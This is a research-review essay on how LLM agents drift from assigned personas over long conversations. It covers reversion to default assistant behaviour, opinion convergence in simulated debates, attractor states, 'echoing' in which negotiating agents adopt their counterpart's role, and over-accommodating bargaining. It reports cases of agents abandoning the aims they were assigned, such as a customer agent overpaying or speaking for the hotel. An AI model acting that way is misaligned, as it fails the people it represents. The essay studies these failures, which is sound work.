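In the earlier study *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models described their working day to a neutral partner over 18 turns. They played a persona with strong, moderate or low ADHD symptoms, or had no persona. Judge models rated them on a shorter scale, from 0 to 36. The last column of the table gives the reversion index R, calculated from the average scores, with the score at turn 6 as the first behaviour and the no-persona score at turn 18 as the default.

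| Persona | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 | Change | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 | −3.5 | 0.22 |
| Moderate symptoms | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 | −2.4 | 0.21 |
| Low symptoms | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | +0.2 | 0.11 |
| No persona | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.79 | +0.4 | – |

The drift varied considerably between models. For personas with strong symptoms, GPT-5.1's ratings fell by 5.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 1.6. The averages probably understate the drift, because the first rating came at turn 6, after the newer models' steepest decline.

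### Why the extreme personas fade most

The strong persona lost the most points and the low one barely changed. But the strong and moderate personas both moved about a fifth of the way to the default. The strong persona lost more points because it was further from the default, as one would expect if every persona moved toward the default at a rate proportional to its distance from it. The low persona also rose toward the default, but this is very weak evidence, because it was only 1.7 points away and the model without a persona rose by more.

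Regression to the mean can't explain why the average score in the ADHD experiments fell from 27.5 across 200 conversations to 7.6. The effect arises when someone selects cases for their extreme first scores. Suppose a researcher picks the 20 gruffest of 200 bicycle sellers on the first turn. Some of them will have been gruff partly by chance, so the group will probably be milder on the second turn even if the sellers haven't changed. In the ADHD experiments, the researchers assigned the strong symptoms in advance and averaged all the conversations, so chance highs and lows largely cancel out.

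The personas may have been moving toward the model's default behavior or just becoming fainter. For ADHD symptoms, the two look almost the same because the default shows almost none. They can be distinguished with a persona that has less of some quality than the default. For example, an agent playing someone cold should become warmer if it is returning to the assistant's default, but its replies might become flat and generic if the role is only getting fainter.

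*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested assigned personas over 100 turns with a GPT model, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three became warmer and more humanlike when playing a cold persona. A sarcastic persona became less adversarial, especially with DeepSeek and GPT, while Gemini was the most stable. The gap between each persona and the same model's default narrowed over the conversation. This is good evidence that the models revert to their defaults, because the cold persona gained warmth, which its prompt had suppressed.

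The students may instead have kept their personas but had fewer chances to show them. For example, a conversation may move from a chaotic maths lesson to weekend plans, where a judge has little inattention to rate. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) examined this in a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, with five models and nine replies per conversation. In one condition, a partner model chatted freely with the student. In the other, the student answered fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, with two follow-ups on each.

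In free conversation, scores fell by 4.0 points out of 36 for students with strong symptoms and by 2.8 for those with moderate symptoms. With the fixed questions, both fell by only 0.1. The models could evidently still draw on their personas late in the conversation. But the questions may also have worked as reminders, since they were about students' inner experience during a long lecture or the challenges they face when working with others, which are hard to describe as a student with ADHD without mentioning a symptom.

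The later experiment gives some reason to doubt that changes of subject explain the whole decline. The conversation partner had instructions to keep to lectures, group work and homework, and the students still lost almost three quarters of their initial score. However, the conversations were longer, and nobody reports how well the partner kept to those subjects. A comparison that held the subject constant without asking directly about symptoms would help settle this.

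### What each instrument can miss

The same student persona can look stable or faded depending on how it is measured. In *Stable Personas*, the models also filled in an ADHD questionnaire about themselves at each checkpoint. When assigned strong symptoms, they scored 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while the judges saw the persona clearly fade in the conversation. The questions are directly about the qualities in the prompt, so the answers can show whether a model can still describe its role, but they are weak evidence of whether the model is still acting on it.

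For the moderate persona, the questionnaire is even less useful. In the follow-up by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, models with the bare prompt "You are a student" scored 18.2 on it, and models assigned moderate symptoms scored 18.0. A moderate persona could therefore revert completely with almost no change in its score. The judges could tell the two groups apart from each student's account of a school day, giving the default students an average of 4.4 and the moderate ones 16.6.

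Model judges can rate almost any quality, including sarcasm and evasiveness, but only as it appears in the text. They also become less reliable as a persona fades. In *Stable Personas*, agreement between the three judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five psychologists' average ratings of 20 texts agreed closely with the judges', but those texts were single accounts of a working day, not passages from late in a conversation.

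The experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues gives firmer evidence on refusals than on style, because its judge was more reliable on refusals. The judge agreed with a human rater on 98% of refusals. When it scored fidelity to the character on a five-point scale, it matched the rater's score exactly 64% of the time and came within a point 94% of the time. For the quality of general answers, agreement was barely better than chance.

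Li and colleagues' programs avoid such disagreements because they always give the same text the same score. But they can measure only what a program can detect, such as the price in a seller's message. It would be hard to program a check for whether the seller is still arguing for that price. The probes also vary in difficulty. An agent told to speak French can easily do so when asked about London, but a question about disappointment makes it harder to follow an instruction to be joyful. A low score may therefore reflect a hard question, so only the change in score over the rounds is informative.

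Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use a measure that needs neither a judge nor a separate program for every prompt. They ask the agent about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation, and then ask again at later turns. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Drift at turn t is

D(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

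where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t and E is the embedding. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so D is 0 for identical answers and grows as their meanings diverge.

D measures how far an agent has moved, but not in which direction. An agent that becomes more like an assistant can have the same D as one that becomes more like its partner or more extreme. A researcher could recover the direction by also embedding the answers of the partner and the no-persona model, then checking which the agent approaches. D may also miss changes that matter. "I won't take less than $85" and "I won't take less than $55" are nearly the same sentence, but the second seller has given up its aim. Because D compares later answers with the agent's own first answer, an agent that barely adopted its role and stayed there would appear perfectly stable.

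Whichever measure of drift researchers use, they also have to apply it to the model's default assistant manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) introduces a test of how far that manner drifts in long coding sessions. The test takes snapshots of a session at 12 positions and puts 25 probe questions to the model at each one. A judge rates the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Across 23 models, the average drift ranged from −0.15 points, or effectively none, to 0.83.

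### From these personas to opponents

Few of the personas in these experiments were adversarial. The students had symptoms that made them disorganised and impulsive, but they were chatting with a friend. Gaston and Mary Sibley are villains, but they were talking to a polite interviewer or someone who wanted a recipe, and had nothing to gain at the user's expense. The sarcastic persona was the closest to an opponent, but only in its manner.

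The findings probably do carry over to an opponent's manner. A hostile or sarcastic tone is far from the assistant default, so it can weaken a lot. If it follows the same pattern as the students, much of the change will come in the first few replies, and a test that compares only turn 10 with turn 20 will miss it.

The effect of the conversation's subject is harder to predict. Personas lasted longer when the conversation kept returning to them, as in the interviews and the fixed questions about school, so a buyer who mentions the price in every message might help the model stay in its role as seller. But personas faded fastest when users made ordinary requests, and a model trained to be helpful might treat "Could you come down a little?" as an ordinary request and agree.

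None of these experiments shows whether an opponent gives up its aim, because none of the agents had anything to win or lose.

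## Whether drifting agents return to the model's own views

A debater can drift from its assigned position as well as from its assigned manner. A softening position counts as reversion only if it moves toward the opinion the model gives when it isn't assigned one, rather than toward the opponent's position or a compromise.

Suppose one model plays both a Republican and a Democrat, who each rate the seriousness of climate change from 0 to 10. The Republican starts at 2 and the Democrat at 9. When the model isn't assigned a party, it answers 8.

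| Destination | Republican (starts at 2) | Democrat (starts at 9) |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's position | Rises toward 9 | Falls toward 2 |
| The midpoint | Rises to 5.5 | Falls to 5.5 |
| The model's default | Rises to 8 | Falls to 8 |

The Republican's rating rises in every case, so it is weak evidence until it passes 5.5. The Democrat's rating is more informative because it barely moves if agents drift toward the model's default view. Two Republicans who start at 2 and 3 would be an even better test. Neither can get far above 3 by moving toward the other, so if both climb toward 8, something else is moving them.

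To find the model's default view, researchers can add a third agent with no assigned party and track its ratings too. But this agent also takes part in the debate and might persuade the others, so researchers also need to run some debates without it.

### Partisans and a Default agent

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) used this design with models that are now very old, mainly a version of GPT-3.5. The model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The third agent, called the Default agent, was told only "You are an American". The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, with 40 runs per topic. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation, as Li and colleagues did with their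 probes.

The Default agent hardly moved, while the partisans drifted toward it, mostly in the first round. On three topics, the Default agent leaned toward the Democrat, and the Republican shifted a lot toward it. On illegal immigration, the Default agent was roughly midway between the partisans, and both moved toward the middle, so their movement could be either a return to the model's own view or a compromise.

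The partisans drifted in the same direction when the researchers removed the Default agent, so its arguments can't be the whole explanation for the drift. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate, whether or not the Default agent was present. With Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, only the partisan farther from the model's default position moved. Movement toward an opponent doesn't easily explain these last two results.

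To test whether agents drift toward the model's own views, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed those views. They asked a Republican agent 100 political questions, 20 times each, and trained Mistral on the 2,000 answers. Then they repeated the debates with the original personas. All three agents, including the Democrat, now rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers had the opposite effect or almost none.

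This is good causal evidence that a model's own leaning influences the characters it plays, because the personas stayed the same and only the model changed. It doesn't show that assistant training gave the model its original leaning, which could also have come from the text it first learned to predict. The retrained model may also have adopted the Democratic role more weakly from the start, so some of the change may not be drift.

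### A similar debate with an outside judge

Taubenfeld and colleagues had the agents rate their own attitudes, whereas *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model to rate each statement from 1 to 7. Its Neutral, Republican and Democratic agents, mostly built on Llama 3.2, debated for ten rounds between opening and closing statements. The Republican agent generally moved toward the Neutral one, while the Neutral and Democratic agents stayed about where they had started.

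That looks like reversion, but this Neutral agent is a poorer baseline than the Default agent. The researchers told it to listen to both sides and told the partisans to influence it, so its position may partly reflect those instructions. It was also closer to the Democrat, so the Republican could have been moving toward either of them. The pattern also didn't hold on gun control, where the Republican softened at first and then hardened its opposition.

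The Republican shifted most when the researchers announced the closing statement. They measured this with the ratio

(middle average − final position) / (middle average − opening position)

which is positive if an agent ends by returning toward its opening position and negative if it moves further away. The Republican's average was −2.18 with the announcement and −0.03 without it. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that pressure to commit brings out the model's underlying Democratic leaning. But the closing statement was supposed to reflect any shifts in opinion, so the prompt may simply have invited a concession. The ratio also becomes very large when an agent's average position is close to its opening one.

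As in the earlier study, pairs of Republican agents debating alone didn't become more extreme. Typically, one of the two abandoned its persona and argued against the other. When a Neutral agent joined them, however, the Republicans hardened their position on illegal immigration. A pull toward the model's default views can't explain that shift, which may have depended on having someone to persuade.

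### How strongly the default pulls

The direction of movement is not much help when the partner and the default lie on the same side. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, therefore estimated how strongly each one attracts an agent. They assigned two copies of a model opinions between −2 and 2 and had them discuss one of 12 statements for five rounds. Without its smaller terms and the weakening of each effect over time, their equation for the change in an agent's opinion is

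change = a × (partner − self) + b × (default − self)

where a and b are the strengths of the two pulls. Suppose an agent at −2 talks to a partner at −1, and the model's default is 1. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the agent's opinion changes by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 in that round, and nine tenths of the change is due to the default.

The researchers used the agents' changes of opinion to estimate the default opinion they drifted toward, then compared it with the opinion the model gave when assigned none. The two roughly matched. In all six models, the pull toward the default explained more of the change in opinion than any other single factor. But in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the most capable of the six, the pull toward the partner's opinion tended to be at least as strong, and opinions changed least overall.

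Some agents drifted toward agreeing with the statement under discussion, rather than toward their partner's view or the model's default. When agents based on a variant of the Mixtral model discussed the statement that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky, they ended up agreeing with it more than the model's default would predict. They also tended to agree with its negation, so a researcher who asked only one version of the question could mistake this tendency to agree for an opinion.

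In larger groups, assigned opinions seem to matter little. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents posting about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and repeatedly reminded each agent of its assigned opinion. They predicted an agent's next opinion as a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its assigned opinion and a single opinion shared by every agent. Including the shared opinion reduced the error in the predicted group average by up to 88%. The assigned opinion never received a weight above 0.04.

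Those weights apply to one step at a time. If the fitted equation runs until opinions settle, all the assigned opinions together account for at most 12% of any agent's final position, and the shared opinion accounts for the rest. The shared opinion may not be the model's default, because Probine and colleagues inferred it from the posts and didn't ask the model for its opinion when none was assigned. They caution that it may also reflect the prompts or the way they scored the posts. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that agents usually reach a consensus that depends on the subject and on the model's biases.

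### Where long debates end up

Two copies of a model can also settle into a shared style of conversation that has little to do with their opinions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* ran 20-turn debates between a supporter and an opposer on 20 topics, including zoos and school uniforms. The debaters were either copies of one model or two different models. In a control condition, both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". The researchers converted each reply into a vector and compared the vectors of the final replies.

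Self-play debates began alike and then diverged by model. Each model's debates tended to settle into their own set of behaviours, which the researchers call an *attractor*. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar behaviours. The discussants' behaviour also differed by model, so the opposing roles alone didn't create the attractors.

The regions are probably less distinct than the main score suggests. That score divides the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own endings. The researchers treat anything above 1 as separation, and their results ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. But the score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical endings would score 2. On another measure, where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means completely separate ones, grouping by model scored only 0.07, though even that is unlikely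 to be due to chance.

The study doesn't report how many debates reached an attractor. In the best-known example of one, Anthropic found that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with very few words. Even in automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

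By the end of the 20-turn debates, the agents resembled an ordinary assistant only in some ways. Average agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the messages became more positive. An assistant might well behave like that. But the agents also hedged much less and appealed less to logic and more to feeling, which is unlike a careful assistant.

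The individual endings were stranger. Copies of GPT-4o mini repeatedly praised each other's commitment, and Nemotron repeated slogans. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped debating to comment on the conversation, while Claude Opus 4.5 produced lines such as "Stillness shared". The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* gives an example in which two copies of GPT-5.2 behaved like assistants without a user. They drafted successive versions of a "Growth Contract", each asking the other for personal details that neither had.

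These endings complicate the idea of reversion, because a debater may return to the model's default behavior without becoming a useful assistant again. If copies of the model with no assigned role also end up exchanging compliments by turn 20, then that is the default at that turn, and a debater that does the same has reverted to it.

The researchers also had each agent fill in a questionnaire about its stance after every turn. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents usually moved toward neutral in both roles, and GPT opposers became more supportive. Grok held a strongly supportive stance throughout. It also leaned toward support as a discussant, so a Grok supporter that kept its stance was not necessarily resisting a return to the model's own views.

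### Whether a softer opinion means a lost aim

A debater can rate its opponent's view more favourably while still trying to win. In a sample debate from Taubenfeld and colleagues, a Republican agent named Andrew begins by questioning whether human activity is the only cause of climate change and arguing that illegal immigration is a more pressing issue. By the end, Andrew is "open to finding a solution that balances both sides", but still argues that illegal immigration is more pressing.

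The questionnaires may not measure the character's opinion. In one version used in the attractor study, agents gave their own stance, and in another they rated how correct each statement was, given the conversation. An agent playing a committed opponent could rate a statement as correct and still oppose the policy. But the results of the two versions were very similar, so the answers may mix the role's position with the model's own judgement.

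Agents can also change what they tell a group without changing the answer they give alone. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo agents different nationalities and put them in groups of five to discuss questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. In debates where one agent disagreed with the other four, the dissenter gave its original answer again afterwards 54% of the time. Many of these dissenters had expressed a different view to the group, so a researcher who read only the transcript would have wrongly concluded that their answers had changed.

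Most of this study's detailed results suggest that instructions to debate made the agents more consistent than instructions to collaborate did. The abstract states the opposite, and later papers have repeated its claim.

| Behaviour | Collaboration | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming another nationality | 0.5% of messages | 0.018% of messages |
| Giving a final answer that nobody had given before | 1.64% | 1.1% |
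| Lone dissenter changing its private answer | 51.3% | 46.0% |
| Member of a unanimous group changing its private answer | 13.0% | 14.5% |

The debate figure for nationality is uncertain, because Baltaji and colleagues elsewhere report it as one in 2,000 (0.05%). Either way, it is far below the figure for collaboration. The debate prompt told agents to defend their perspective, which may have reinforced their personas.

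Debaters' actions are better evidence of their aims than the opinions they report. In the attractor study, rebuttal fell from about 16% of the argumentative content in the opening turns to 6% in the last ones, so the agents were opposing each other less. But some may have run out of new objections after 20 turns rather than changed their aims. A binding vote at the end would be a more direct test, since an agent assigned to oppose the proposal could praise its opponent for ten turns and still vote no.

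## Agents that take over their opponent's role

In the debates, an agent whose opinion softened usually kept arguing for its own side. An agent that echoes instead writes a message whose language or decisions fit its partner's assigned identity rather than its own, as *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) defines the term.

In one conversation, a customer agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro books a room from a hotel agent built on GPT-5. The customer bargains sensibly, accepts $140 for the night and gives its name as John Smith. After the hotel confirms the booking, the customer replies as if it were the hotel and the hotel agent were John Smith. It says, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeats the reservation details and adds, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

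Other researchers had noticed such slips but treated them as a nuisance. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that the developers of one business benchmark reported a 5% error rate in a sample of 20 simulated customers and expected more advanced models to fix the problem.

### Buyers and sellers with private scores

Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce released the study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. In the revised version, they report over 2,500 conversations from 66 pairings of a customer agent with a seller agent. The 22 customer agents used a handful of models at different reasoning settings, and the three sellers used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents booked hotel rooms, sold cars or negotiated supply contracts. In a fourth setting, a medical consultation, a patient agent talked with a doctor agent.

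Each agent had a private scoring rule, or *utility*. In the published hotel prompt, the customer wants a king bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150. It gains a point for every dollar below $150 and loses one for every dollar above. Wi-Fi is worth 5 points, and breakfast and late checkout are worth 3 each. The hotel gets 10 points for a booking, 0.1 for each dollar of profit and 1 for each extra amenity it sells.

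Shekkizhar and colleagues describe the settings as not adversarial because both sides can gain from some extras. The agents' aims still conflict over price, so they count here as mild adversarial personas. The prompts told both agents to be friendly, so the study can't show how a hostile agent would behave.

GPT-4o read each conversation in full, judged whether an agent had echoed, and identified the agent and its first out-of-role message. Human reviewers classified 150 conversations and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them. They used the same written criteria, so their agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but not that they are correct. The measured rates also depend on which model is the judge. On a shared sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38.3% to 46.2%.

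### How often agents echo, and when

The rates varied enormously between models.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4o | 58% in car sales, 25% in hotels, 17% in supply contracts |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10% |

For some models, the rate of echoing varied widely between settings, by about 43 percentage points each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the three kinds of sale, most models echoed least in supply contracts. Rates were substantially lower in the medical consultations than in the sales.

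Reasoning before replying helped only slightly. Models echoed in 37.7% of conversations without reasoning and 32.8% with it, and the rate was almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The researchers also tried three descriptions of the customer's identity. The minimal one said only "You are a customer agent". The "behavioural" version added that the agent needed accommodation and wanted good value. The "identity boundary" version also said that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. Some models improved modestly with more detailed descriptions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at a high rate with all three.

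Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that poor prompts aren't the only cause of echoing. They are probably right, since GPT-5 rarely echoed with the same prompts, but their prompts were a weak test. "Customer agent" sounds a lot like "customer service agent", and the prompt promised the customer a commission, as if it were in sales. The identity boundary described whose interests the agent served, but didn't rule out speaking as hotel staff. It also said the agent was booking a room for itself, while the instructions below it still said the booking was for a human. A reply format in which agents state their role every time worked much better, reducing echoing to 9%.

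Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. The average was 6.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so it typically began near the end, when the agents were confirming the deal and saying goodbye. The stage of the conversation may matter as much as its length. Adding several turns of small talk before the bargaining could separate the two. Echoing should then begin later if the closing stage causes it, or at about the same turn if length does.

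GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, two of the most stable models, slipped earlier, on average around turns 3 and 4. These averages come from few cases because the two models rarely echoed. An agent that slips this early may have misunderstood its role from the start, which is closer to weak adoption of the role than to drift.

All of these models now have newer successors, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

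### Completed deals that hide the failure

The agents completed their task in 93.2% of all conversations. A company that tracked only this figure would think its agents were working well, because a booking counts as complete at any price and regardless of which agent sounds like the guest. Conversations with echoing didn't end early either. They were about a turn longer than the others. But the researchers checked only completed conversations for echoing, so the completion rate doesn't show whether echoing makes completion less likely.

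In the published transcripts, echoing also doesn't always lead to a bad deal. The budgets in this table assume that the hotel customers had the published prompt.

| Customer | How it spoke | What happened to its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hotel | Confirmed the room to the hotel and offered further help | Accepted $160, which is $10 over budget |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hotel | Welcomed "Mr. Smith" to the hotel | Had already agreed on $140, which is $10 under budget |
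| Gemini 2.5 Pro, car | Offered to "include" a backup camera for the dealer | Cut the price with the camera from $36,000 to $35,000 |
| o3, supply contract | Wrote a proposal to sell battery cells | Stopped trying to buy them |
| Claude Sonnet 4, hotel | Spoke as a customer throughout | Accepted $175, which is $25 over budget |

The first customer paid $20 extra for late checkout, which was worth only 3 points to it. Its score fell from 15 to −2, but the booking still counted as complete. The car buyer talked like a dealer but saved $1,000 because the real dealer accepted its offer. Shekkizhar and colleagues present the last conversation as an example of an agent that kept its role. The agent did keep its manner, but it got the worst deal of the three hotel bookings.

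An echoing rate is therefore a poor measure of how often agents stop pursuing their aim. The judge's criteria exclude the negotiation's outcome by design, so an agent could accept a terrible price without being marked as echoing. Salesforce's article *The A2A Semantic Layer* uses the word more loosely. In its example, a shopper's agent asks for a full refund on a pair of shoes, then calls the shop's 15% fee reasonable and suggests charging more. Most of that exchange is accommodation, although the agent ends up arguing for the shop.

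### Copying the partner or returning to the assistant

A hotel clerk answers questions, confirms arrangements and offers further help, much like an assistant. If a model playing a customer starts to sound like the clerk, it might therefore be copying its partner or reverting to its default assistant behavior.

The main evidence that models drift back to being an assistant is that agents playing customers took over their opponent's role more often than agents playing sellers did, in all three kinds of sale. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to post-training, in which the model nearly always provides a service to a human. On this view, selling is much closer than buying to the role the model learned. Salesforce likewise reports that current models usually perform much better as the business than as the customer.

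Two features of the study may exaggerate the difference. First, the researchers chose seller models they considered unlikely to echo, although one of them, GPT-4o, echoed often as a car buyer. Second, the judge's hotel prompt listed several signs of a customer talking like the hotel, but it mentioned the hotel talking like a customer only in a closing instruction, with no list of signs. The judge and the human reviewers, who had the same prompt, may therefore have overlooked sellers that sounded like customers.

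Some of the transcripts suggest reversion more directly. The customer that overpaid for late checkout said, "I've saved that offer for you". The researchers read this as something a hotel would say, but the customer agents had been told to book on behalf of a human and had a tool for storing offers. An ordinary assistant would say the same thing to the person it was booking for, so the agent may have mistaken the hotel for that person rather than switched sides. In a reasoning trace from another hotel booking, a customer agent decided not to mention its score because "the user" wouldn't care about it. "User" is the usual word for the person an assistant serves.

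The greeting to Mr. Smith looks more like copying, because it closely follows the hotel's own confirmation and an assistant has no reason to welcome anyone to the Business Center Hotel. When Fraile Navarro's agent lost its persona, it had no partner's role to take over, and it identified as Claude.

The medical consultations are also some evidence against reversion to the assistant role. A doctor gives information and advice, as an assistant does, so if reversion caused the role switches, agents playing patients should have been especially likely to act as the doctor. One patient began to interpret its own blood sugar readings, but such cases were less common than in the sales conversations. The lower rate could also be due to post-training, which may make models wary of acting as doctors.

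There is also no default baseline, so the study can't show whether the echoing customers came to resemble the same models without a persona.

### A replication and a look inside a model

Luo and Laban used the same definition of echoing in a later study of three other models. A "client" with a personal problem talked to a "responder" that was supposed to chat like an ordinary person. In one condition, the client received a standard transcript with fixed role labels, which could make its partner's messages look like its own. Human raters found echoing in every pairing.

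| Client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek echoed most when talking to copies of themselves, but Qwen didn't, so self-play doesn't consistently increase echoing. Each pairing had a sample of 50 conversations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

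When Luo and Laban relabelled every message as coming from "self" or "partner", human raters found no echoing. Confusing labels therefore seem to have caused much of the problem in this experiment. They are a less likely explanation for the Salesforce results, because each of those agents kept its own version of the conversation.

A model judge can also be misleading when echoing is rare. The judge flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, although humans found none. The Salesforce study used a different judge, but some of the few cases attributed to GPT-5 could also be false positives.

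One client in the replication had asked for help with its finances. After the responder made a brief suggestion, the client asked, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" and later promised, "I'm here for you." The responder's prompt had told it not to give structured advice or be overly supportive, so the client was being more supportive than its partner was supposed to be. Reversion explains this more easily than copying does. But the responder had already offered a little advice, and this is a single conversation. The success of relabelling doesn't show which explanation is right either, because, as Luo and Laban note, clearer labels could both prevent a client from copying its partner and remove cues that prompt it to behave like an assistant.

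Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for signs of the assistant in the internal activity of the model Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on real dialogues twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's, and used the average difference in its internal activity as a "user" direction. This direction pointed modestly away from most of the assistant-like traits they tested, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative.

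Jeong and colleagues then had the model play the user in 100 conversations, with the assistant's side taken from existing records. Activity in the user direction declined over the turns. This suggests that a simulated user gradually becomes less like a user internally, even when it can't influence its partner. But they didn't measure echoing, and the partner was again an assistant, so the decline could come from copying the partner or from reverting to the assistant role.

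### How to tell the two apart

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the agent a partner that doesn't behave like an assistant.

| Agent being tested | Partner | If the agent copies its partner | If the agent reverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | Hotel clerk | Speaks as the clerk | Offers help, much like a clerk |
| Hotel clerk | Angry guest | Complains and demands a discount | Remains helpful |
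| Guest | Another guest who wants the last room | Argues as if it were the other guest | Suggests a solution that suits both |

The Salesforce study mostly tested the first pairing, where the two predictions are nearly the same. The second pairing would provide good evidence of copying if the clerk began to complain, but a clerk that stayed helpful might be either reverting to assistant behavior or playing its role. The third pairing is the most informative because neither guest has a service role, so an agent that starts offering help can't be copying its partner's role.

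The same model should play every role, and the judge should have equally detailed criteria for each. The partner's messages should come from a script, because two live agents could both revert and then imitate each other. The experiment would need a default baseline at every turn. Each guest should book for itself, so that "I've saved that offer for you" can't be a message to a client.

Baltaji and colleagues' discussions between agents of different nationalities are closest to the third pairing, since no agent had a service role. The agents rarely claimed another nationality, which suggests that copying is uncommon without a partner in a service role. But they ran on an old model, and the figures are shares of messages rather than conversations. If each conversation had ten messages, the 0.5% rate during collaboration could mean that up to 5% of conversations included such a claim, which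 is within the range for GPT-5 as a customer.

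## Competitive agents that become too accommodating

An agent can keep its assigned identity and still concede too much. The hotel customer, for example, never echoed but overpaid. A generous deal doesn't prove that an agent was too accommodating, though, because the payoffs may justify it.

Suppose the bicycle seller accepts $72 from a buyer who would have paid $85. The seller may no longer be trying to get a high price, which could be a reversion to the assistant default. It may still be trying but bargain badly, for example by cutting its price before the buyer makes an offer. Or it may have given up $13 because the buyer runs a rental shop and will return for ten more bicycles if the first deal goes well. In that case, the payoffs justify the lower price and the seller hasn't been too accommodating.

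A single sale at $72 looks the same in all three cases, but the seller's other behaviour should differ.

| Cause of the soft result | What else the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Its competitive aim has faded | Keep conceding when the other side gives nothing back, even at the very end |
| It bargains badly | Also miss gains that would cost the other side nothing |
| Cooperation pays | Stop conceding when the other side stops cooperating, or when no future rounds remain |

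### A game in which conceding pays

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit falls as their combined output rises:

profit = own output × (15 − own output − rival's output)

If both firms make 5 units, each unit earns 5 and each firm earns 25. The table shows one firm's profit at two levels of output.

| | Rival makes 3.75 | Rival makes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes 3.75 | 28.1 | 23.4 |
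| Firm makes 5 | 31.3 | 25.0 |

In a single round, the firm earns more by making 5, whatever its rival does. When both make 5, neither can earn more by changing only its own output, even to a quantity outside the table, so this pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*. But both firms would earn more if they both cut output to 3.75, so the game is *non-zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain doesn't have to be the other's loss.

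Now suppose the game lasts ten rounds, and the rival starts at 3.75 and then copies the firm's output from the previous round. A firm that always makes 5 earns 31.3 in the first round and 25 in each of the other nine, for a total of about 256. A firm that always makes 3.75 earns about 281. A purely selfish firm should therefore limit its output, at least until the last round, when its rival can no longer respond.

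This depends on the rival cooperating in return. If both firms are selfish and know when the game ends, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn any later cooperation, so neither has a reason to do that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Cooperation between agents told to maximise their own profit

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents built on Gemini Pro play this game and a second one. In the second, agents bid for a resource, and each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. When two agents both value the whole resource at 2, the Nash equilibrium is for each to bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still each get half the resource but earn 0.9.

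How the agents played depended heavily on the prompt. When told to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled on the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over several rounds, they changed their moves very slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first moves. When they had no information about the number of rounds, their play became unstable.

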